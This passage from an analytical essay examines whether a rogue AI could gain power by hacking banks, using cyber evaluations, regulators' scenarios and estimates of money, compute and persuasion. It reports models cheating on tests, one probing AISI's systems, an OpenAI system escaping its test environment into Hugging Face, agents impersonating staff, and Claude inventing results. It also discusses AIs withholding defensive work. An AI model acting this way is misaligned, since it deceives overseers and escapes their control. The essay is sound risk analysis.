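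Test scores can also overstate a model's ability, because the model may have seen the answers. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100 per cent on one of OpenAI's tests of exploiting flaws, but 39 per cent when the company rebuilt the test with flaws from the previous three months. Irregular found a related problem when it tested whether GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai), could find flaws that researchers had put into publicly available code. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code. In other tests, it repeatedly reproduced code from memory even though Irregular had told it not to.

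The Decoder reports that every leading model AISI checked for cheating on its cyber evaluations tried to cheat. One model, given a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible, ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, and set off a security alert. AISI said the attempt might have worked against weaker security. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got into the systems of the company Hugging Face, in an intrusion that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as inadvertent.

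### An espionage campaign in 2025

Evidence about defended networks with real people on them has to come mainly from investigations of actual attacks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes the best-known case, in which intruders used the company's Claude model against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic said with "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible.

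Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the work, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). People did the rest, including choosing the targets and deciding at a few important points whether to continue. The intruders breached only a small number of the organisations they targeted, according to Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025). Claude also exaggerated what it had found and occasionally made results up, so someone had to check its work.

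This was misuse, not loss of control. The people behind the campaign picked the victims, wanted the information and deceived the model about what it was doing. The AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, but that figure doesn't measure how close it was to managing without them. Most of the work in an intrusion is laborious, and a machine can do nearly all of it while people still make the few decisions that give the operation a purpose. A rogue AI would have to make those decisions itself, and well enough to get something it could use from a breached network. The campaign gives little evidence of whether an AI could do that. It also didn't test whether an AI could get money out of a bank, because the intruders wanted information.

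The campaign shows that real attackers already handed most of their work to an AI in 2025, using models much weaker than the ones that beat Zero Energy. The percentage needs some caution because it is Anthropic's own estimate, from its records, of what its product did. Anthropic had those records because the attackers used a model that ran under its control. If they had run an open-weight model on their own machines, Anthropic would not have had those records.

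### How long the lead lasts

The most capable models have always been closed, meaning that their developers keep the parameters private. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry, working with Jaeho Lee, estimated that gap in October 2026 using an Epoch AI index that combines scores from several cybersecurity tests. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at the time, scored 160. Among closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, from March, had scored 157, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, both from April, had scored 162 and 165. By October, the best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

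In July, AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months, using different tests on an earlier group of models. It had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The two organisations' ranges overlap, so half a year is a reasonable guess at how long an ability stays exclusive to the companies that develop it first.

The companies that release open-weight models are aware of the danger. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai said in August that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the parameters for two weeks while it strengthened the safety controls. The extra work doesn't seem to have helped much. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of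 the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Irregular's results were similar, with GLM-5.3 refusing none of the 13 attack scenarios it tested.

Despite its willingness, GLM-5.3 completed only three of the 13 scenarios, even counting any that it managed only once in several tries. Irregular still called this the strongest result it had recorded for an open-weight model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from late October that, for six releases of a popular web browser, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks before users had received the updates that would have protected them. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

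Another Chinese company, Moonshot, tried to limit the hacking ability itself by removing material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The model is still very good at hacking, most likely because hacking relies heavily on programming and planning, which Moonshot had strong commercial reasons to improve.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) evaluates a model that anyone has been able to download since November. On three new ranges with stronger security than the older ones, Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. Neither could complete AISI's hardest range. AISI concluded that the gap between open and closed models had broadly held. But anyone could now download a model with much of the increase in ability that had alarmed people in the spring.

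In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was increasing the "speed, scale, and sophistication" of cyber threats. "The timeline is not years, it is months," their statement said, as quoted in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. The statement also told executives that having security controls was not enough, and that they had to be confident the controls would work in a real incident. Uren (2026) took the warning to mean that the agencies no longer believed they could keep AI's cyberattack abilities out of the wrong hands.

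A six-month gap helps defenders only if they use it. Anthropic used the spring's lead to give Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Many people, and possibly other AI systems, will be able to do next year what the most capable AI can do today. A rogue AI would therefore have less of a monopoly than Bostrom's takeover scenario requires, but there would be many more chances for someone to lose control of an AI.

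### Weaknesses in cryptography

All of these evaluations concern flaws in particular software or in how someone has set it up. In December 2026 two laboratories announced more fundamental results about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. Banks rely on it to exchange payment orders, and cryptocurrency networks rely on it to check signatures.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the algorithms that secure internet traffic while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses come from the algorithms' mathematics, so they have existed as long as the algorithms have. The companies told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to reveal. The statement doesn't name the algorithms, and the companies have not published their methods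 or the exact dates of the discoveries.

In their statement, the companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, a reassurance repeated in the headline of CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026). They also say the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which are newer forms of cryptography that use different mathematics and are designed to withstand future quantum computers. Outsiders can't check these claims because the evidence is secret, but the US government took the discoveries seriously enough to mention them on 2 December, when it called for a faster move to the new standards.

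Much of the worry was about RSA-2048, a standard that many online financial services use. Its security depends on the difficulty of factoring a number about 617 digits long into its two primes. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026). That rules out the worst case for banks, in which an AI could already impersonate them at will. It leaves open which algorithms are weaker than people thought, and by how much. A weakness can cut the work needed for an attack a thousandfold and still leave far more work than anyone can do.

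The discovery supports the first premise of the takeover argument more than the second. Models found something important about mathematics that specialists had missed, the sort of surprise Yudkowsky has long expected from machine intelligence. But finding a weakness is much less than gaining control of a bank account, and researchers looking for such weaknesses reported these before anyone is known to have used them. The discovery also suggests that public evaluations may lag behind what the laboratories have, since the models involved were unreleased when the companies tested them.

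Fixing the problem will take longer than fixing an ordinary software vulnerability, which the program's maker can correct with an update. Everyone who relies on the weak mathematics has to move to different algorithms, often on both ends of a connection. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the US government's call for a faster move but set no shared deadline. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know better than almost anyone what the weaknesses are, plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and the most critical ones sooner. They had previously expected the move to take several years.

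## Can the financial system's defences keep up?

Replacing weak cryptography is one of many repairs that banks now have to make. In a bulletin on AI, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, describes finance as one of the most heavily attacked and most closely connected parts of the economy. Banks depend on outside suppliers and on long chains of software, some commercial and some free for anyone to use. A flaw anywhere in a chain can affect a bank, even if the bank doesn't know who wrote the faulty software.

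According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), an attacker needs only one flaw that everyone else has overlooked, while defenders have to deal with far more across their own systems and their suppliers'. Old software makes defence harder. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the European Union body that looks for risks to the financial system as a whole, explains in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) that the designers of many older systems weren't thinking about security. Banks, unlike attackers, also have to keep their services running and test every change before they make it.

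But defenders have some advantages too. They own the systems, so they can watch what happens on them, change every password and disconnect a machine without asking anyone. They also keep backups. If a rogue AI loses its access to a network, it has no legal way to regain it, while defenders can ask a court to freeze stolen money and regulators can order a bank to act.

Banks also use several layers of controls, so that an intruder who gets past one meets another. The layers give less protection against an attacker who is good at beating all of them, as a highly capable AI is likely to be. Suppose a bank has three controls that work independently. If each stops nine attackers in ten, one attacker in 1,000 gets past all three. If each stops only half of the more capable attackers, one in eight gets through, which is 125 times as many. Layers are still worth having. In the Bangladesh theft, controls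 at other institutions stopped most of the payments.

### Finding flaws and repairing them

Finding flaws faster can help attackers or defenders. If a software company finds a flaw first and every customer installs the repair, nobody can use that flaw. The Bank of England gives examples of companies doing this. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 bugs in one month, about 20 times its normal rate. The security company Palo Alto Networks usually announces fewer than five vulnerabilities a month, but in May 2026 it announced 26, and AI models had found most of the problems behind them.

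The companies that use the software then have to apply all these repairs. A bank has to check that a flaw is real, decide how serious it is, find out which of its systems contain it, give the job to the right team, test the repair and install it without interrupting service to customers. AI can help with each step, but the Bank of England warns that AI may help attackers find and use flaws more than it helps with this longer process.

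A bank could install repairs much faster and still be no safer. As a hypothetical example, suppose attackers used to need 21 days to exploit a newly announced flaw and a bank needed 30 days to install the repair, so the bank was exposed for nine days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day and the bank cuts its own to ten, it is still exposed for nine days for each flaw. If there are also five times as many flaws, its total exposure is five times what it was.

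The ESRB calls this a "collapse of defensive time buffers". People who find a serious flaw often give the software's maker up to 90 days to repair it before telling the public, and attackers have usually needed more time after that to build a working attack. The ESRB reports that AI can shorten the period between the first attack and widespread automated attacks from weeks to hours. Publishing a repair can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. In the tests of GLM-5.3, the model produced working attacks on a web browser before users had received the updates, which suggests that this fear is reasonable.

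The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* reports that companies such as Microsoft were issuing more fixes, but that nobody had seen widespread exploitation of the newly announced flaws by the end of August. This is only partly reassuring, because many potential attackers had not yet had a chance to use such capable AI. The developers of the best models were still restricting access to the models' hacking abilities, and the strongest open-weight model of the autumn didn't exist yet.

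Defenders can also do damage by hurrying. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, and the ESRB cites estimates that this cost the 500 largest American companies more than $5 billion. The Bank of England expects that banks will have to install fixes faster and more often, and so will make more mistakes, whether attackers or defenders gain the advantage. When a bank suspects an intrusion, cutting off systems automatically may stop a service that customers need, but waiting for a person to investigate gives the intruder more time.

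The ESRB expects attackers to have a "decisive" advantage in the short to medium term and defenders to benefit more in the long run. It offers little support for the long-run claim beyond saying that earlier changes in technology went the same way. A better argument is that a program nobody changes contains a limited number of flaws, so defenders who keep finding and removing them should eventually have none left to fix. But people change programs all the time, and AI now lets them write new code much faster. Defenders will get ahead only if they also use AI to stop new flaws from reaching customers, and if somebody pays to replace the old systems that nobody can safely alter.

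### What financial authorities fear

In 2026 several authorities looked at whether this contest could endanger the whole financial system. The most prominent warning came from Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 countries set up after the 2008 financial crisis. On 31 August the FSB (2026) published his letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors. Muncaster (2026), in *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*, quotes his warning that AI could change the "speed, scale and economics of cyber risk" and so undermine confidence across the market. This is more likely because so many firms depend on so few technology suppliers.

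Bailey asked governments to make the safe release and deployment of advanced models a priority. Seers reported for Reuters that many countries have no system for managing this. Bailey also asked financial firms to prepare for trouble at several institutions at once, and to be able to restore their most important systems from "bare metal", which means reinstalling everything from clean copies on empty computers in case an intruder has tampered with what was there before.

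Some coverage went further than the FSB did. The Record, in its headline, calls AI cyber risk the most immediate concern facing the global financial system, and Stanciuc (2026), in *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system*, also ranks it above every other item on the FSB's list. The FSB's press release uses the words "most immediate concern" in a passage about AI models, after warnings about government debt, private lending and overpriced shares. It could easily mean only that hacking is the most urgent of the risks from AI.

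Stanciuc reports that the letter cites a July intrusion into Hugging Face by an OpenAI system that had escaped its testing environment. This is a better example of loss of control than most of the evidence financial authorities use. But it is one incident and the victim wasn't a bank, so we can infer little from it about how well banks would cope.

The Bank of England's report, published in July, has more detail. It sets out three ways in which things could go:

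- In the best case, defenders find and repair flaws faster than attackers can use them. Banks are under constant strain, some repairs cause outages, and firms come to depend on a handful of AI companies for their security, but the losses stay manageable.
- In the middle case, the largest banks defend themselves well and many smaller firms and suppliers don't. An attack on one shared supplier, or a decision to shut it down as a precaution, then interrupts many institutions together. Trouble at energy or telecoms companies could spread to banks in the same way.
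- In the worst case, AI gets much better at attacking, attackers soon get hold of it, and banks are slow to adapt. The number of known but unrepaired flaws rises sharply, and the same flaw could let attackers into several institutions at once. Payments, trading and settlement (the final exchange of money and assets) could all be disrupted.

The Bank gives no probabilities, but events since July have made the best case less plausible. It required that AI not quickly become much better at attacking and that criminals not quickly gain that ability. By November, GPT-6 Astra had beaten Zero Energy and anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro. The best case now depends mainly on how quickly banks and their suppliers adapt, and there is little public evidence about that.

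The Bank recommends that banks repair flaws faster, keep track of the outside software they use and be able to recover quickly. It is also considering whether the most important services need a separate backup system that could provide a minimum level of service while the main one was out of action. Smaller firms may need shared tools, because they have fewer specialists and can't spread the cost over as many customers. In a joint statement in May, the Bank, the Treasury and the FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator, had already told firms to consider automated and AI-enabled defences that could work at the speed of AI attacks.

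The ESRB is more alarmed than the Bank, although they rely on some of the same evidence. It writes that AI models can carry out fully automated attacks on complex systems, and cites results from The Last Ones, where models from late 2025 completed an average of only 34 per cent of the steps and the newest models completed them all. The Bank also uses AISI's tests, but points out that they included no active defenders. It also cites METR's finding that AI agents inside leading companies could plausibly start running without permission, but not robustly. The Bank's reading is more careful, though its evidence predates the harder tests of the autumn.

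European banks in particular may not be able to get the best defensive tools, because nearly all the leading AI companies are American or Chinese. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to its most advanced models because of American export controls, which interrupted the flaw-finding programme it had begun in the spring. The suspension was short, but a bank whose defences depend on a foreign model could lose them because of a decision in another country. According to PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026), the ESRB called on the EU to build up its own capacity and expertise. It also wants AI companies, software makers, banks and governments to coordinate, because no single bank can repair a flaw in software that all of them use.

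*Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (IMF, 2026) focuses mainly on a similar concern, the "blast radius" of a breach, meaning how much damage it causes and how far it spreads. The IMF wants governments to take part because private firms have too little reason to manage the risk adequately. A bank pays for its own security, but if it fails, other banks and their customers bear some of the cost.

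### The worst cases, and what attackers would gain

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the public version of its assessment of the most serious risks to the country, includes a scenario close to the worst case, for which the government has a plan. An earlier version of the scenario appears in the Cabinet Office's *Malicious attack*. In the scenario, a hostile state or criminal group attacks a financial market infrastructure, an organisation that other institutions rely on to complete their transactions. The attackers overwrite its data and encrypt an available backup. Its systems are down completely for at least a week and partly for a few weeks more.

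The Cabinet Office expected recovery to take months and thought permanent data loss was a strong possibility. But The Record reports that, in the latest register, restoring systems could take years, and people who no longer trusted their balances might withdraw their money in large numbers. The Bank of England, the Treasury and the FCA have a joint framework for responding to such an attack. The scenario is meant to give planners something severe but reasonable to prepare for, not to forecast what will happen, and it doesn't depend on the attacker having AI.

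People are behind the attacks in the ESRB's scenarios too. In one, criminals use AI to rob smaller banks and cryptocurrency companies. Most of the banks lose little and only one has to be wound up or rescued, but several cryptocurrency companies have large losses and some go bankrupt. Customers move their money to bigger banks for fear of being next. In another, foreign intelligence services hack into most of Europe's large banks and financial authorities within three months and stay there. In the most severe, a state attacks payment and settlement systems while spreading false information, then leaks its AI model so that criminals can join in. The ESRB describes the scenarios as illustrations and doesn't estimate how likely they are.

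So the authorities are mostly studying misuse rather than the risk that AI takes control for itself. Much of their advice would help in both cases, since fixing a security flaw keeps out both criminals and a rogue AI. Other protections depend on who is attacking. For example, restricting access to a model keeps criminals from using it, but doesn't help if the model itself is the attacker.

Disrupting a bank would not by itself give an AI power. An AI that stopped British payments for a week would do enormous harm, but it wouldn't control anything new afterwards. It might even hurt its own plans, since it would need working payment systems to rent computers or pay people. It could still use disruption as a threat, or to distract people while it did something else, but a distraction would only help if the other activity gained it power.

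Of the ESRB's three scenarios, the spying one comes closest to giving the intruders a lasting advantage, even though banks carry on working as normal. For years, the intruders learn what banks and regulators are planning and can act first. But these intruders are intelligence services, which pass the information to companies that can use it to compete for business. An AI on its own would first have to find people or companies willing to act on its information.

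### Could defensive technology stop a superhuman hacker?

The authorities mostly hope to limit the damage. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has argued that defensive technology could do better, even against AI systems far more capable than today's. He made this argument in an essay responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which an AI wins the trust of its makers and the American government and later kills nearly everyone. Kokotajlo (2025) quotes and answers parts of the essay in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, where several other researchers join the discussion.

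The alignment researcher Abram Demski summarises the argument there. For the sake of discussion, Buterin accepts the story up to the final attack, then goes through the AI's tools (biotechnology, hacking and persuasion). He concludes that success would be "far from a slam dunk", partly because defenders would have advanced technology too. If the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, Buterin writes, the second-strongest can put sensors and air filters in buildings. By the same reasoning, if one AI can find every flaw in a bank's software, another that is nearly as good could have found and repaired most of them earlier.

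Buterin wants society to "armor the sheep" more and hunt wolves less, which means making likely victims harder to hurt instead of relying on a central authority to catch every attacker. A powerful AI could take over such an authority and use it for attacks. Some official plans carry this risk. The Bank of England, for example, welcomes a proposal by GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, for a national defence system that uses advanced AI. A shared system could protect small firms that can't protect themselves, but anyone who took control of it could get into many places at once. Buterin would rather give individuals AI systems that are loyal to them and run on their own computers.

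Kokotajlo agrees that protecting targets is better where possible, but notes that society deals with murder by catching murderers, because nobody can make everyone bulletproof. Finance has always needed both protective measures, such as repairing software, and action against attackers, such as freezing the Binance money.

Demski's more damaging reply is that, in the scenario, AI systems would be producing all the defensive technology, and the best of them would be working together against people. If a defence stood in their way, they could fail to invent it or build a poor version. A bank that followed the official advice and installed AI-enabled defences would then be relying on technology made by the systems it was trying to keep out.

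The researcher Tom Davidson thinks people might notice if an AI held back on defensive work. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for their own list. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had missed, that would be suspicious, and the company could retrain the AI to stop it from holding back. Kokotajlo answers that experts disagree about priorities all the time, so an AI could work on many impressive projects and leave out the few that mattered without the omission ever looking clearly deliberate.

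Software should be easier to check than most things. A bank can ask AI systems from several companies to look for flaws in the same program, and in some cases a computer can check a mathematical proof that the program does what its specification requires. It is much harder to know that an AI has reported every flaw it found. Comparing several systems helps only if they don't all miss the same flaws or cooperate in hiding them, and Demski points out that companies train their models with similar methods on similar data. AISI found that every leading model it checked tried to cheat on its tests, which is a reason not to trust a model's account of its own work. But cheating on a test is very different from conspiring with other models, and there is no comparable evidence that models from rival companies would cooperate against their users.

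The size of the leading AI's advantage also matters. Kokotajlo fears that defenders whose AI was six months behind would lose. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of each other and at least one had a trustworthy system. Davidson thinks six months would be fine, because an AI would need years to build the physical things required for a takeover. That argument is good for robots and factories but weaker for hacking, which doesn't require building anything physical. If the length of tasks AI can handle keeps doubling every 4.2 months, the rate METR measured, an AI with a six-month lead could handle tasks about 2.7 times as long. Defenders who own the network and have had time to repair it could plausibly make up for that. If AI began to speed up its own development, as it does in *AI 2027*, a six-month lead would be a much larger advantage.

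Yudkowsky, who commented before reading the essay, raised the simpler problem that people often don't build defences in time even when they could. Yudkowsky wrote that AI systems had already worsened some users' delusions, and asked where the AI was that talks people out of them. Banks have stronger reasons than most to prepare, because they lose money when they fail and regulators inspect them. But banks have known for years about the old systems and slow repairs that worry the Bank of England.

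Buterin's case is therefore strongest if several companies have AI of similar ability, at least one of those systems is trustworthy, and people install the repairs before they need them. Demski's reply is strongest if one group of AI systems is far ahead and people have stopped checking its work. Today's situation is closer to Buterin's, because rival companies are only months apart and people still run the banks' defences. Every security job that a bank hands to an AI it can't check moves it a little closer to Demski's scenario. Clean backups kept off the network, and staff who have practised rebuilding from them, would help in both situations.

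## Would money and digital access add up to power?

Even if the defences failed and an AI obtained several billion dollars, it would still need lasting control to take over. The argument's third premise is that an AI could use the money to gain that control.

It seems obvious that extra resources must help. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets out when they do. Compare the plans an AI could carry out now with a larger set that includes all of those plans and some new ones. Then

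value of the best plan in the larger set ≥ value of the best plan in the smaller set,

because the AI can ignore the new plans and use an old one. But this holds only if the old plans are all still available, at no extra cost, and work as well as before. Getting hold of money or computers takes time and may provoke a response, so an AI could end up with more resources and worse prospects. An AI with $6 billion that the FBI is looking for can afford many things, but it can't go back to being unnoticed.

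### What money could buy

An AI with money could buy most of what people sell to strangers online, including computing time and people's work. Karnofsky points out in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that people can generally rent a server without showing up in person, and that human allies could sign contracts for an AI.

Even a record theft is small compared with what AI companies spend. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The stolen Binance funds that weren't frozen would cover about five weeks of that spending. A rogue AI might not need to spend as much, though, since it wouldn't have customers to serve or new models to train. The cost of a given level of AI performance has also fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to researchers cited in Epoch AI's *Economic impact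 of AI*. If that continued, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $77 million in a year.

The AI could also earn money honestly. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* put the cost of an hour's worth of debugging at $1 to $10 with OpenAI's GPT-5, against $50 to $100 for a human engineer. The AI could charge less than the engineer, but so could anyone else who rents an AI. Karnofsky imagines each copy earning as much as a very well-paid person, which assumes that pay would not fall after hundreds of millions of new workers arrived.

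Keeping the money is harder, because an AI has no legal standing. It can't own a building or open a bank account in its own name, so a person or company has to hold its property for it. If that partner kept everything, the AI couldn't sue. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that a power-seeking AI would want property rights that people now hold, and would get resources in whatever way used up the fewest of its own, including theft. But courts, banks and neighbours wouldn't knowingly respect a thief's claim to stolen property.

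Hidden wealth is also less useful than open wealth. Rich people influence public life largely by doing things in the open, such as buying companies, paying for political campaigns and building factories. Sellers, banks and tax offices want to know who they are dealing with, and they ask more questions about larger sums. An AI could work through a respectable human partner, but that partner would have the public influence and could use it differently. Money would buy an AI a lot of help, but only while it kept paying and its helpers had no better offer.

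### How many copies could run?

Computing power is more useful to an AI than to a human thief, because the AI can use it to run more copies of itself. Karnofsky based an estimate of their number on two figures. One is the computation needed to train a human-level AI, which he put at 10³⁰ operations, each a single addition or multiplication. The other is the computation needed to run one copy, 10¹⁴ operations per second. The formula is

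copies = training computation ÷ (computation per second per copy × seconds).

A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the same computers could run

10³⁰ ÷ (10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 320 million copies for a year.

Karnofsky rounds this to 300 million copies, about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. If each copy needed a hundred times as much computation, there would be about 3 million, which is closer to the workforce of the world's largest employer (2.1 million) than to the population of a large country.

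Karnofsky adapted both figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimated AI's computing needs partly by comparison with the human brain. His figure for the computing power needed to run the AI is about a tenth of the report's central estimate, and his training figure is about ten times what the report expected to be available in 2036. Using the report's figures for both would also reduce the number of copies to about 3 million. Karnofsky says that using the report's central assumptions throughout would increase the number of copies, but the first human-level AI would arrive later.

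Training runs are still far smaller than the 10³⁰ operations he assumed. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI. That is one two-thousandth of the size he assumed, and the formula gives about 160,000 copies for it. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month by the end of 2027. GPT-4's training took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so at that rate the site would need about 18 years to do 10³⁰.

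The computing used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, however. At that rate, a run would reach 10³⁰ operations within five years of Grok 4's, well before 2036. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) argues that computing probably can't keep growing this fast for more than a few years unless AI transforms the economy, because spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

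Karnofsky's figure of 10¹⁴ operations per second to run one copy looks reasonable. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion operations to produce each token, a piece of text a little shorter than a word. GPT-5 typically needs 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do software work that takes a person an hour. A copy would therefore need about 3 × 10¹² to 1.7 × 10¹⁴ operations per second to keep pace with that person. Karnofsky's figure is near the top of that range, so he may have underestimated how many copies a computer could run.

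Companies also have far more hardware than they use for any one training run. Epoch AI therefore looked at the hardware OpenAI had for serving customers in late 2025, which produced roughly 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, so OpenAI's output would equal that of about 80 million people. A calculation based on how many tokens GPT-5 needs to finish real software tasks gives between 2.4 million and 24 million people. Epoch AI settled on an estimate of 7 million, with a range from 400,000 to 300 million.

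*Counting AGIs* quotes two earlier estimates. Tom Davidson expected that the chips used to train GPT-5 could run 3 million copies of it, each producing ten words a second. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought computers could run perhaps 100 million "human-equivalents" once AI reached human level.

| Estimate | Computers counted | Copies or equivalent workers |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Those used for a training run of 10³⁰ operations | 300 million |
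| Same, with a hundred times the running cost | As above | 3 million |
| Same formula, Grok 4's training run | Those used for 5 × 10²⁶ operations | 160,000 |
| Davidson | Chips used to train GPT-5 | 3 million |
| Aschenbrenner | Those in service when AI reaches human level | Perhaps 100 million |
| Epoch AI | OpenAI's hardware for serving customers, 2025 | 7 million (400,000 to 300 million) |

Existing hardware could therefore plausibly run millions of copies, but they could not yet replace millions of human workers. Epoch AI's figure covers only the tasks that AI can already do. In November 2026, its researchers tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on their own everyday work and reported that none met the standard they expect of an employee.

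Large numbers of AI copies would also have to be organised. A critic who tried to turn Karnofsky's argument into a realistic scenario for 2036 asked what a manager would do with a million new staff. A million drones watching a city might be fairly easy to run, but even a thousand office workers need job descriptions, supervisors and a way to avoid undoing each other's work. Better AIs might supervise the others, and research may be easier to divide up than most work. The critic also expected rivals to catch up with the first developer within six months to two years, which leaves little time to organise the copies. Still, the critic found a takeover plausible and didn't think it depended on having hundreds of millions of copies.

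Copies of the AI would need somewhere to run, and a few companies control most of the suitable machines. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that they rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Spare machines may also be scarce. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the capacity to run AI models is growing about 3.4-fold a year while demand is growing about tenfold. An AI that wanted more copies would have to outbid paying customers or take machines that someone was already using.

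### Persuading people and commanding them

An AI might need fewer machines if people did things for it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how persuasive AI is, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person trying to change their minds, and then rated it again. The discussions typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told the participants whether they were talking to an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

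In the first two experiments, the AI moved opinion 13.9 points more than the control conversations did. Debaters who had competed at world championships did 6 points worse than the AI, even though they could prepare in advance and win bonuses of £1,000. After coaching that let them practise against the AI, they were still 4.1 points behind. Professional canvassers from a fundraising company, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations, did 5.9 points worse than the AI.

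Speed seems to explain most of the difference. The AI answered in under a second and wrote nearly 300 words at a time, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, the coached debaters did just as well. Under those limits, the AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

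In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 21p more than the control group, while those who had talked to canvassers, whose company had raised money for that charity for years, gave about 7p more.

The effects mostly wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. Repeated conversations might preserve the effect, but the researchers didn't test that. The participants were also paid for their attention and had at most £1 to lose.

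For a takeover, the average effect may matter less than the rare person who agrees to something extreme. Bostrom thought that a single accomplice would probably be enough. Suppose an AI asked a million people for help and one in 100,000 agreed. It would have ten helpers, but the other 999,990 people would know about the strange request. The experiments are weak evidence about either group, because no participant risked losing a job or going to prison.

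The ability to persuade people is also much weaker than the authority to command them. A company director or a general can usually expect people to follow even orders they dislike, because of pay, law, habit or fear. Those orders stay in force when people change their minds, whereas a persuader has to start again. To command people, an AI would need an institution that already commands them, or enough money or threats to create one.

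An AI could partly get around this by impersonating people. Epoch AI reports that in October 2026, during an outside company's safety evaluation, AI agents probed its website and impersonated its staff, though they didn't access any private data. An AI that passes for someone's boss can use the boss's authority until the employee checks with the real one. It couldn't run an organisation this way for years unless the real boss was cooperating or had stopped paying attention.

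### What information is worth

An intruder with digital access can copy information without needing a bank to approve a payment. The AIs Karnofsky describes also produce valuable information, such as inventions and trading strategies, which they could give to human allies in exchange for help.

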